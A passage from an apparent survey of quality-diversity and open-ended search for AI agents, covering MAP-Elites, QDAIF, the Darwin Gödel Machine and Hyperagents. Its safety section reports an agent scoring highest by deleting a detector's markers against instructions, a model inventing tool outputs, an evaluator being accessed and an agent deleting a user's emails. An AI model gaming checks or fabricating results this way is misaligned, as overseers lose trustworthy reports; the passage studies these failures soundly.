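The evolutionary runs could also switch to a different kind of algorithm. All the main experiments started from the same program, which compresses the data at random and then improves its answer step by step. For one type of problem, the search replaced this method with Cholesky factorisation, a textbook method that solves the equations directly, and roughly halved the running time.

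## Quality-diversity algorithms

A quality-diversity algorithm aims to return the best candidate of each of many kinds, whereas an ordinary search returns one overall winner. A design competes only with designs of its own kind, so a strong agent that drafts, tests and retries can't replace a weaker agent that works differently. Researchers first tried the idea mostly on robots and small neural networks and have since adapted it to language models.

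### Novelty search

The robots that solved Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze while ignoring the goal came from novelty search, a forerunner of these algorithms. It scores a candidate by how far its behaviour lies from the behaviour of earlier candidates. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it finished. If μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* candidates that behaved most like *x*, the novelty of *x* is its average distance from them:

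ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to areas it has already explored.

Suppose an agent's behaviour is the number of model calls it makes per task, *k* is 3, and the earlier agents made 2, 3, 3 and 4 calls. A new agent that makes 3 calls has neighbours at distances 0, 0 and 1, so its novelty is 0.33. An agent that makes 12 calls has neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 9, so its novelty is 8.7. The search would build on the second agent even if it solved no tasks, and might then move on to agents with 30 calls. Robots wandered off in much the same way when the maze had no outer walls. Lehman and Stanley argue that most tasks allow only a manageable number of really different behaviours, and they recommend the method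 for those tasks.

Novelty search also needs many evaluations. In the easier of the two mazes, where both methods always succeeded, it needed 18,274 on average, compared with 56,334 for selection by fitness. In the harder maze it needed 35,109. That many evaluations is practical for a simulated robot but not for an agent that must run a benchmark for each one.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, bring the score back in. The user chooses a few descriptors and divides each into ranges. The combinations of ranges form a grid, each cell of the grid is a niche, and the algorithm looks for the fittest candidate in every cell:

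```
archive = empty grid
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if fewer than G candidates exist so far:
        child = a new random design
    else:
        parent = the elite of a randomly chosen filled cell
        child = mutate(parent)
    cell = the cell that matches descriptors(child)
    score = fitness(child)
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > fitness of its elite:
        archive[cell] = child
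return archive
```

Every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, whatever its score. Fitness matters only when a child lands in a cell that already has an elite.

Here is an invented run for a coding agent that can execute commands on a user's computer. One descriptor is the number of model calls per task, in three ranges (1–2, 3–5, and 6 or more). The other is whether the agent checks each command before executing it. That makes six cells. The search tries eight designs on 100 tasks:

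| Design | Calls | Check | Solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one draft | 1 | no | 50 | fills a cell |
| B: draft, test, retry | 4 | no | 62 | fills a cell |
| C: B with a better retry prompt | 4 | no | 66 | replaces B |
| D: one draft, then a check | 2 | yes | 48 | fills a cell |
| E: several drafts and a vote | 8 | no | 65 | fills a cell |
| F: C with worked examples | 5 | no | 64 | loses to C |
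| G: D with a retry | 4 | yes | 58 | fills a cell |
| H: E with more drafts | 10 | no | 67 | replaces E |

The final archive holds five designs:

| | 1–2 calls | 3–5 calls | 6 or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | A (50) | C (66) | H (67) |
| Check | D (48) | G (58) | empty |

A search that kept only the five highest scorers would end with H, C, E, F and B, none of which has a check. It would drop D as soon as F arrived, so it could not build G from D. If the model proposed G anyway, the search would drop it one step later, when H arrived.

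Researchers usually describe an archive with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that have an elite, and the QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness:

coverage = filled cells / all cells, and QD-score = Σ fitness(elite of cell *b*), over all filled cells *b*.

The archive above has a coverage of 5/6, or 83%, and a QD-score of 50 + 66 + 67 + 48 + 58 = 289. The five top scorers occupy only two cells, so their coverage is 33% and their QD-score is 66 + 67 = 133. The best agent in each set solves 67 tasks.

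QD-score adds up the scores of the elites in every cell of the grid, so it can rise without any improvement in the best candidate. Three elites that solve 20 tasks each add as much as one that solves 60, and a finer grid raises the total because it has more cells. An ordinary search isn't designed to fill the grid, so it will usually score lower than a quality-diversity algorithm. Comparing the best candidates from each method, or having people judge the results, is a harder test for quality-diversity algorithms.

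Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often passes that test too. A child often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a design can improve by passing through niches that nobody would have thought to search. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell. They call their own data preliminary.

### Language models as judges of kind

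A story's genre is harder for a program to measure than the number of model calls. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write the texts, rate them and place them on the grid. QDAIF places a story on a scale from romance to horror by prompting a judge model to choose between the two and using the probabilities of its answers. The probabilities tend to cluster near the extremes, so the cells there are narrower.

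In tests on short opinion pieces and stories, each method had five runs of 2,000 iterations. QDAIF had a higher QD-score than all four baselines, one of which kept only the 100 best-rated texts. That baseline did no better overall than using the same prompt repeatedly.

QDAIF still beat the top-100 rule when people judged the texts, but its lead over the repeated prompt mostly disappeared. On a QD-score based on human readers' ratings, QDAIF got 0.772, the repeated prompt 0.767 and the top-100 rule 0.650. They also rated individual texts from the repeated prompt slightly higher than QDAIF's, at 4.13 against 3.90. The readers were co-authors and colleagues who did not know which method had produced which text.

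Another experiment used GPT-4 to write 200 poems per method, in five genres and five tones. Poems were rated from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD-score across the 25 combinations of genre and tone was 250. QDAIF, which rewrote poems from its archive in a different genre and tone, scored 130. Rewriting a single starting poem scored 99, and asking for poems with no further guidance scored 76. But QDAIF had trouble producing some kinds of poem, such as limericks, so the researchers added a version that named a genre and tone for each rewrite. This version scored about the same as asking for new poems with a named genre and tone, without an archive.

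This fits a remark by Mouret and Clune that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if you can move directly from one cell to another. You can't do that with robot blueprints, because nobody knows in advance which blueprint gives a robot of a certain height and weight. It is often possible with a language model, because you can ask for a dark limerick or for an agent that makes at most two calls. The archive may still help improve the designs within each cell.

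Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, combine the two approaches. Their prompt lists a sample of elites with their fitness and descriptors, then gives a target, such as the descriptors of an empty cell and a fitness about 20% above the best on the list. The model fills in a solution for that target. This did better than ordinary MAP-Elites in most of their tests, but the solutions were short lists of numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, so the result may not carry over to agent programs.

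### Prompts built from a grammar

*Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) applied MAP-Elites to prompts without using a language model to write them. A grammar, a set of rules for combining parts, assembles each prompt from a request, a question and an answer format. The prompt may also include a role, worked examples, or an instruction to think in a certain number of steps. Mutation changes one of these parts, for example the number of examples.

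The experiments included four small models and seven reasoning tasks, with ten generations of 50 prompts and 50 questions per prompt. A grid grouped the prompts by their number of examples and reasoning steps, and coverage was the share of cells containing a prompt that scored above 55%. MAP-Elites covered over 60% of the grid in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in 6. Average coverage across all runs was 69% for MAP-Elites and 51% for random search.

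The 55% bar is low, though, because six of the seven tasks have two possible answers. On these tasks, a model guessing at random has about a 24% chance of clearing the bar by getting at least 28 of the 50 questions right. If five prompts leave the model guessing, the chance that at least one of them fills a cell is about 75%. The number of reasoning steps is also a doubtful descriptor, because the models could output at most three tokens, so an instruction to think in ten steps could not produce any written reasoning.

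On the one task with three possible answers, both methods filled exactly 20% of the grid, and only prompts without examples did well. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because no candidate belongs there or because the search hasn't found one. Here, cells may have stayed empty for a third reason, that candidates exist but none of them performs well.

### Islands and grids in program search

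AlphaEvolve and similar open-source systems combine a grid with islands, which are populations that evolve separately. They use islands because, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), parent selection in a single population can concentrate around an early high-scoring program. With islands, that program can take over only its own population until the next migration, when the search copies some of the best programs from one island to another.

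Novikov and colleagues mention MAP-Elites and islands as the inspiration for AlphaEvolve's database, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that they give no further details. The paper describes how OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, combines the two. Each new program joins its parent's island and competes for one cell of that island's grid. A separate list of the best programs from all the islands also supplies parents.

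*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for ranking search results, uses the same arrangement. Its descriptors are code length and edit distance from the rest of the population, where edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A program that has already migrated can't migrate again, which limits the spread of copies.

Descriptors such as program length and edit distance are easy to compute, but they capture little of how a program works. In Ran and colleagues' GPU kernel searches, the code stayed varied while nearly all the best kernels used the same computational approach. A grid based on these descriptors could fill up with versions of one idea.

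CodeEvolve, which also gives every island its own grid, recommends a program's score and running time as descriptors. These don't identify principles either, but they let some slow or low-scoring programs survive. In tests with a small open model, *CodeEvolve* found that both the grid and the pattern of migration were key to beating AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. CodeEvolve's total radius was 2.9396, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.9379.

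The full CodeEvolve system has a clearer benefit. On a version of the problem with 26 circles, a basic evolutionary search without CodeEvolve's additions needed more than twice as many evaluations to do as well. But those additions also include showing the model several other programs for inspiration, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the grid.

### Filters, tasks and population-wide signals

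ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter keeps near-copies out of its database. But the filter can only reject programs, and if the model keeps proposing the same principle in new wording, it may accept every version.

There is no clean measurement of what the filter adds. *CodeEvolve* compared the systems on nine mathematical problems, using the same model and budget for all of them, with three runs each. ShinkaEvolve's average result was worse than OpenEvolve's on eight of the problems, and CodeEvolve had the best average on six. CodeEvolve's own developers ran this comparison, and the systems differ in many ways besides the filter.

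GEPA preserves variety without descriptors. It keeps a Pareto front over individual tasks, so each task works somewhat like a niche. However, this protects only differences in which tasks a prompt solves. If two agents solve the same tasks but only one checks its commands, the one that checks gets no extra protection. A single lucky answer can also keep a poor prompt on the front.

Agrawal and colleagues' finding that the Pareto rule outperformed a greedy rule is still among the best evidence for any of these mechanisms, because they changed only how they chose parents and measured ordinary accuracy.

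*VendiEvolve* calculates signals over the whole population, without a grid or labels. These signals serve as a warning of a collapse in variety and help keep programs with different meanings in the model's prompt. The paper reports better final results on circle packing and also recommends the method for seeing what happens inside a search.

More variety doesn't always come with better scores. Pham, Doan and Huynh, in *HSEvo*, compared four systems that write rules for solving optimisation problems. Every system used GPT-4o mini, with a limit of 425,000 tokens and three runs per problem. On two of the problems, packing items into bins and planning a route, the averages were as follows (lower error is better):

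| System | Bin packing: diversity | Bin packing: error | Route: diversity | Route: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5.86 | 3.17 | 5.81 | 1.09 |
| HSEvo | 5.68 | 1.07 | 5.41 | 0.02 |
| FunSearch | 4.97 | 2.05 | 5.24 | 0.09 |
| ReEvo | 4.91 | 2.48 | 5.15 | 0.05 |

EoH had the most variety and the worst results on the first two problems. On a third, it again had the most variety but tied with HSEvo for the best score. Pham and colleagues conclude that a search must balance exploring and refining, and present their own system, HSEvo, as an example.

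The figures are too noisy to settle this. HSEvo's error on bin packing was 1.07 ± 1.11, and FunSearch's was 2.05 ± 2.01. HSEvo also tunes the numbers in its programs with a separate optimiser, and this tuning, rather than diversity, could explain its good scores. The diversity index is an entropy that Pham and colleagues chose not to adjust for the number of programs, so a system that writes more programs within the token limit can get a higher value.

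Better feedback can matter as much as variety. On the 26-circle packing problem, *optimize_anything* (2026) reports a total radius of 2.63598 after 63 evaluations. OpenEvolve, with the same model proposing changes, reached 2.6307 after 200. The *optimize_anything* system gave the model the position of every circle, the size of any overlaps and a picture of the packing. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from this feedback.

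### Different models as mutation operators

An archive can only keep the variety that the mutation operator produces. AlphaEvolve uses two models to generate mutations. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash provides a breadth of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro provides depth. But both belong to the same family, so they may tend to propose similar changes.

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested models from two companies in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer memory. The search used MAP-Elites with two descriptors: how much of the memory a program touched, and its code length multiplied by its survival time.

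One experiment compared a single search with four parallel searches, which either all used the same model or each used a different one (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The total number of model calls was nearly the same, at 250 per round for the single search and 62 for each of the four. After every round, the parallel searches exchanged their best programs, which served as new opponents and could also fill empty cells in another search's archive.

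The first two result columns below describe the combined archives. The last column gives the share of human-written programs that the searches' best programs beat or tied with, averaged over the four models.

| Search | Coverage | QD-score | Beat or tied with human programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 | 71% |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 | 70% |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 | 77% |

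Running four copies of one model didn't widen coverage, so the increase to 80.6% seems to come from mixing models. The exchanges also support this. Between different models, 42% to 48% of the programs received fell into cells that were empty in the receiving archive. Between copies of the same model, the figure was 9% to 14% for three of the models and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The QD-scores are harder to compare because a program's fitness depends on its opponents, and the parallel searches collected extra opponents from each other. The gain against human-written programs is a fairer measure of quality, but it is modest, and for three of the four models it is smaller than the variation between runs.

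This result also comes from only one game, and mixing models doesn't always help. In Ran and colleagues' search for molecules, a pair of models scored slightly lower than the better model did alone. Mixing probably helps most when the models tend to produce different solutions and each is good enough at the task for its unusual solutions to work.

### Limits and possible remedies

An archive can protect a niche only after the search has reached it. In the six-cell example, the cell for agents with a check and at least six calls stayed empty, and nothing in MAP-Elites makes the model propose such an agent. A model that keeps returning to the same few structures, as most models did in Gurkan and colleagues' experiments, may never fill that cell.

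The usual remedy is to search directly for the missing kinds of solution, as Lim and colleagues do with empty cells. Li and Ramakrishnan (2026) do this with islands in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*. Their system, TopoFE, writes small programs that calculate new columns for a data table. It has one island for each of five families of calculation, such as arithmetic combinations, group averages and changes over time. Because each island's model writes only for its own family, early success in one family can't crowd out the others.

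When an island stalls, TopoFE shows programs from that island and another one to the model and prompts it for a hybrid. For example, the hybrid might divide a store's average sales over the past week by its sales three days ago, which combines time and arithmetic. Li and Ramakrishnan report that TopoFE beat most existing methods across 29 datasets. But a person has to name the families first, so this works only for kinds of design that somebody has already thought of.

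The choice of descriptors causes a similar problem. In the six-cell grid, an agent that writes its own tests first and an agent that votes over three drafts might both make four calls without a check, so they would compete for one cell and the search would discard one of them. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports that when the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The paper suggests asking a language model which descriptors people would care about. Methods without descriptors, such as GEPA's, avoid this choice but offer no control over which differences survive.

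If a model judges the descriptors or the quality, the search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. QDAIF's judge mostly agreed with people, but the agreement weakened for texts that it rated between 0.995 and 1, the top of its scale. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests that some of these texts had features that raised the judge's rating but didn't appeal to readers. Similarly, if a judge read an agent's code to see whether it included a checking step, a check that approves every command would count. It would probably outscore a real check because it would never block a useful command.

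Using several judges may help, but only if they miss different things. Measuring the descriptors directly is safer where possible. For the agent, the search could plant some harmful commands and count how many the check stops. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) takes some of its code descriptors from syntax, including whether a program is iterative, recursive, functional or built on libraries. Its classifier was right on 93.5% of 200 samples that people checked.

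Guo and colleagues report 46.4% higher coverage than QDAIF on coding and writing tasks. However, much of their method differs from QDAIF's. It evolves the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of the prompt's words, and one kind of mutation takes nine runs of the model. The varied programs it produced also helped to generate software tests that covered 34% more unusual cases.

Finally, every cell needs evaluations, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites takes a great many. A search limited to 30 agents averages five per cell if there are six cells. With four descriptors of five ranges each, there are 5⁴ = 625 cells, and 30 agents could fill less than 5% of them. Most agents would then have no competitor in their cell, so almost any design would survive.

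*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up...* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids this growth by fixing the number of regions in advance, however many descriptors there are. A search with a small budget could use ten regions, though each would then contain quite different designs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) save evaluations by exploiting the fact that elites from different cells tend to have a lot in common. A search can concentrate on designs that share those features, but this could steer it away from a good design that has none of them.

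When scores are noisy, an agent that gets a lucky score can keep its cell for the rest of the run, even against better agents. Guo and colleagues deal with this by retesting the elites from time to time, which leaves fewer evaluations for new designs.

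## Open-ended search

A MAP-Elites grid stays the same for the whole run. Once every cell of the six-cell grid holds an agent, the search can only replace those agents with better ones of the same kinds. An open-ended search has no fixed final goal and is meant to keep producing new and useful things, so part of its set-up has to change during the run. The tasks may get harder, the standard for what counts as new may shift, or the agent that writes new designs may rewrite itself.

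### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the output at time *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

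- **Novel.** For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stops learning at time *t* will always meet something harder to predict later on.
- **Learnable.** For all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Having seen more of the output always makes the rest easier to predict.

A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns what static looks like, and tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels may go on surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

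Suppose an agent search stalls and, from round 30 on, writes only versions of the draft-test-retry agent. An observer who has read the first 30 designs can predict the principle of design 60 as easily as that of design 40, so the search fails the test for novelty. The observer will still make mistakes when predicting the exact code, because the search keeps changing the number of retries or the wording of a prompt. But those changes are only noise if they are no harder to guess at round 60 than at round 40.

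Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would find nothing new in them. No finite run can strictly meet the definition, which covers all future times, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness up to a time limit. For AdA, an agent trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, they put the limit at about a month of training, after which novelty started to level off.

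The definition doesn't include quality either. A search that produced stranger and stranger agents, none of which solved any tasks, could count as open-ended as long as the observer kept learning from them.

### Changing the tasks

POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates problems and solvers together. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, POET trains a population of agents, each paired with its own simulated terrain. The system makes small changes to the terrains and looks for difficult ones on which some agents do much better than others. It also occasionally moves agents from one terrain to another.

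The transfers help because an agent may learn a skill on one terrain that it would never have learned on another. A coding agent, for example, might learn to write its own tests while solving small puzzles and then use that skill to fix bugs in a large program. With transfers, POET's agents eventually solved terrains that agents trained directly on them could not. POET is still limited by the format that describes its terrains, since agents that can cross every terrain the format can express have nothing new to learn.

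Another problem with a richer format is that most of the tasks it allows are pointless. A system that invents practice tasks for a coding agent could have it sort seven numbers, then eight, then nine, and each task would technically be new. OMNI, by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, on the theory that the model has learned human taste from its training text. Hughes and colleagues cite it as early evidence that language models can guide an open-ended search.

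When a model judges what an open-ended search produces, the search is only as good as that model's judgment. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, warn that the model may not share people's values, and that the search could then produce things that are new but misleading, uninformative or repetitive. If the same model both proposes and judges the tasks, its preference for typical answers may narrow the search at both steps.

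### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that improves its own methods is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes on a benchmark instead.

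Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, a separate model reads records of a parent agent's failures and proposes one new feature. The parent then adds that feature to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The language model doesn't change, so the search alters only the scaffold.

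Any agent in the archive can become a parent unless it already has a perfect score. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely built on. Here are the chances for three invented agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
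|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 30% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 64% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6% |

B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, although A scores higher. Once B has a working child, its weight halves, and A and B become about equally likely to be chosen. This slows the highest-scoring agent from dominating the archive, but the rule only counts children and doesn't compare designs. Ten near-copies of one agent would each get the full bonus for having no children, so the archive could still fill up with agents built on a single principle.

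Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The gain on the full Polyglot set was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had picked an agent whose score on those 50 tasks was inflated by chance.

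They also ran versions with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on the starting agent. This is a weak test of whether variety helps, because that version has to continue from its latest agent even when the last edit made it worse. A fairer comparison is the version that always builds on the best agent, which scored 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. It resembles the greedy version of GEPA, which also fell behind.

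The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench also supports this. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but their descendants outscored all earlier agents. A search that built only on its best agent would have discarded both. But each agent was scored on at most 60 tasks, or 200 for the strongest agents, so a small drop could also be due to chance.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The 8-point gap on Polyglot amounts to four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the other versions have only one figure each. The budgets differed too. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the original agent writes every change.

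Few of the discoveries would surprise an experienced programmer. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a single passage instead of rewriting everything, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Some of these fixes helped other models a great deal. The final scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, but only from 35.6% to 36.8% on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller today.

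### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into proposed changes, and the system can't modify that step. The design also relies on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they get better at their tasks. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the tasks and the meta-agent that writes the changes into one program, which can rewrite both.

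They tested this on two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs on test tasks that the search never used.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
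| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta-agent. Its lead over the version adapted by hand could be due to chance.

The starting agent scored 0.0 on the paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, though the model could presumably have guessed some of them correctly. Much of the difference between runs on that task therefore comes from whether they fixed the format.

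The robot task is more informative about premature convergence. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. They were then tested on writing a reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible. Agents from the hand-adapted system often settled for a robot that stood tall, while those from Hyperagents nearly always got it to jump.

The rewritten meta-agents also worked on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Starting from the usual simple task agent, a meta-agent from the earlier runs produced graders that scored 0.620 within 50 iterations, while the original meta-agent's graders had a median of 0.0. The earlier runs had added tools such as a log of scores and a memory of what had worked. But when the whole system ran for 200 iterations, it scored 0.610 starting from the original agent and 0.640 starting from the earlier runs' agents, which isn't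 a significant difference.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like this "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their main experiments, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Their results are also scores, which don't show how many kinds of design the archive held or whether new kinds were still appearing at the end. Hughes and colleagues' test for novelty would need that information.

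### Programs that evolve against each other

Competition can also keep a search from stalling, because each new winner makes the problem harder for the next program. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tried this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other. In each round, a language model and MAP-Elites evolve a program to beat the winners of all earlier rounds.

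In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but each specialist alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Programs evolved over many rounds against a growing list of opponents became more general.

The winning programs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written programs and measured each winner's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written programs it had not trained on. Over the rounds, the differences in behaviour between runs shrank, but the variety of the code, measured with embeddings, stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do similar work.

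A constantly changing goal doesn't guarantee that a search will keep producing new strategies. If one general strategy works against most opponents, separate searches may all drift towards it. The pressure to change also weakens as the list of opponents grows, because each new one matters less. Someone who looked only at the code could easily miss this convergence, just as the varied code of the GPU kernels made their shared approach hard to see.

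The convergence is weak and appears only as an average over many runs. If the fitted trend held, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Similar results also don't prove similar strategies, since two programs can beat the same opponents in different ways. Every run used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so some of the convergence may come from the model's tendencies rather than the game.

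Preserving variety within each round helped. When Kumar and colleagues merged the MAP-Elites grid into a single cell, so that every program competed with every other, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

### The dispute over safety

Open-ended search may find designs nobody would have thought to try, including safer ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that people will need this kind of discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, and that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system like their Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its own safeguards if safety were part of its score.

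Sheth and colleagues start from the opposite point, that a system that always produces something harder to predict will also produce things whose dangers are hard to predict. This limits what safety checks can establish. Let *R*ₜ(*A*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from a design *A*, and ε the maximum acceptable harm. An early design can pass, with *R*ₜ ≤ ε, while a later one from the same search has *R*ₜ > ε, so approving the search once doesn't ensure that its later results are safe. They add that small changes early in a run can have large effects later, which makes it hard to trace why a harmful design appeared. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described a similar tension between creativity and control in 2020.

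In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent reduced a problem and another only hid it from the detector. The underlying model sometimes claimed to have run a tool and invented the output. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this, with a maximum of 2. One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem through better logging and filters for invented tool calls. Another scored 2.0 by deleting the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing, although the problem remained.

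The search found both a useful safeguard and a way to cheat, and the cheat scored higher. People caught it by reading the code changes, which was feasible because the archive recorded each agent's ancestry and the cheat was only two edits from the starting agent. A long run with thousands of agents would be much harder to check. Cheating also happens outside open-ended search. In an ordinary search with a fixed goal, an AFlow candidate gained access to the evaluator's distance measurement.

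Sheth and colleagues' real-world examples are also weak evidence about open-ended search. In one, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. This was a memory failure in a deployed agent and did not involve a search for new designs. Sheth and colleagues present such cases as early signs of what more open-ended systems might do.

Their formal argument is stronger, but unpredictable output isn't necessarily harmful. The definition they borrow from Hughes and colleagues also requires the output to be learnable, meaning that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting it. That is a reason to repeat safety checks throughout a run. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand its output. This makes human understanding part of the goal, but it doesn't stop a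 system from continuing after that point.

Sheth and colleagues also discuss more optimistic views. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, use open-ended methods to find inputs that make models misbehave, so developers can fix the weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures unlike any that people have tested.

In practice, the two sides differ most over how far to restrict the search. Among other measures, Sheth and colleagues propose keeping it close to behaviour known to be safe, or limiting how much each design may differ from the last. Either rule would make the results easier to check, but would also exclude some of the unfamiliar designs that open-ended search is meant to find. With Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues left the designs free and restricted what the agents could do during the search, running them in isolated containers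 without general network access. This protects the outside world during the search, but anyone deploying the winning agent still has to find out whether it is safe.

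## Whether narrow search hides safer designs

A search that settles early may miss designs that would have been safer and just as capable. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Many designs reach almost the same capability score.
2. Those designs differ in safety.
3. A search that scores only capability chooses among them without regard to safety.
4. A wider search would find the safer ones.

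In the invented six-cell archive, the winning agent solved 67 tasks without checking its commands, and the cell for agents that check their commands and make many model calls stayed empty. If an agent in that cell could have solved 66 tasks, the search missed a much safer design that would have solved only one fewer task.

### Many designs with nearly the same score

Statisticians have long known that very different models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, give the usual definition of a Rashomon set: all the models of a given class whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest. For agent designs ranked by fitness, with *c*\* as the best design, the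 set would be

*R*(ε) = { *c* : fitness(*c*) ≥ fitness(*c*\*) − ε }.

A benchmark underspecifies a design if many designs score equally well on it but behave differently in situations it doesn't cover. The score then gives no reason to prefer one of them, so the choice depends on luck or on details of the search.

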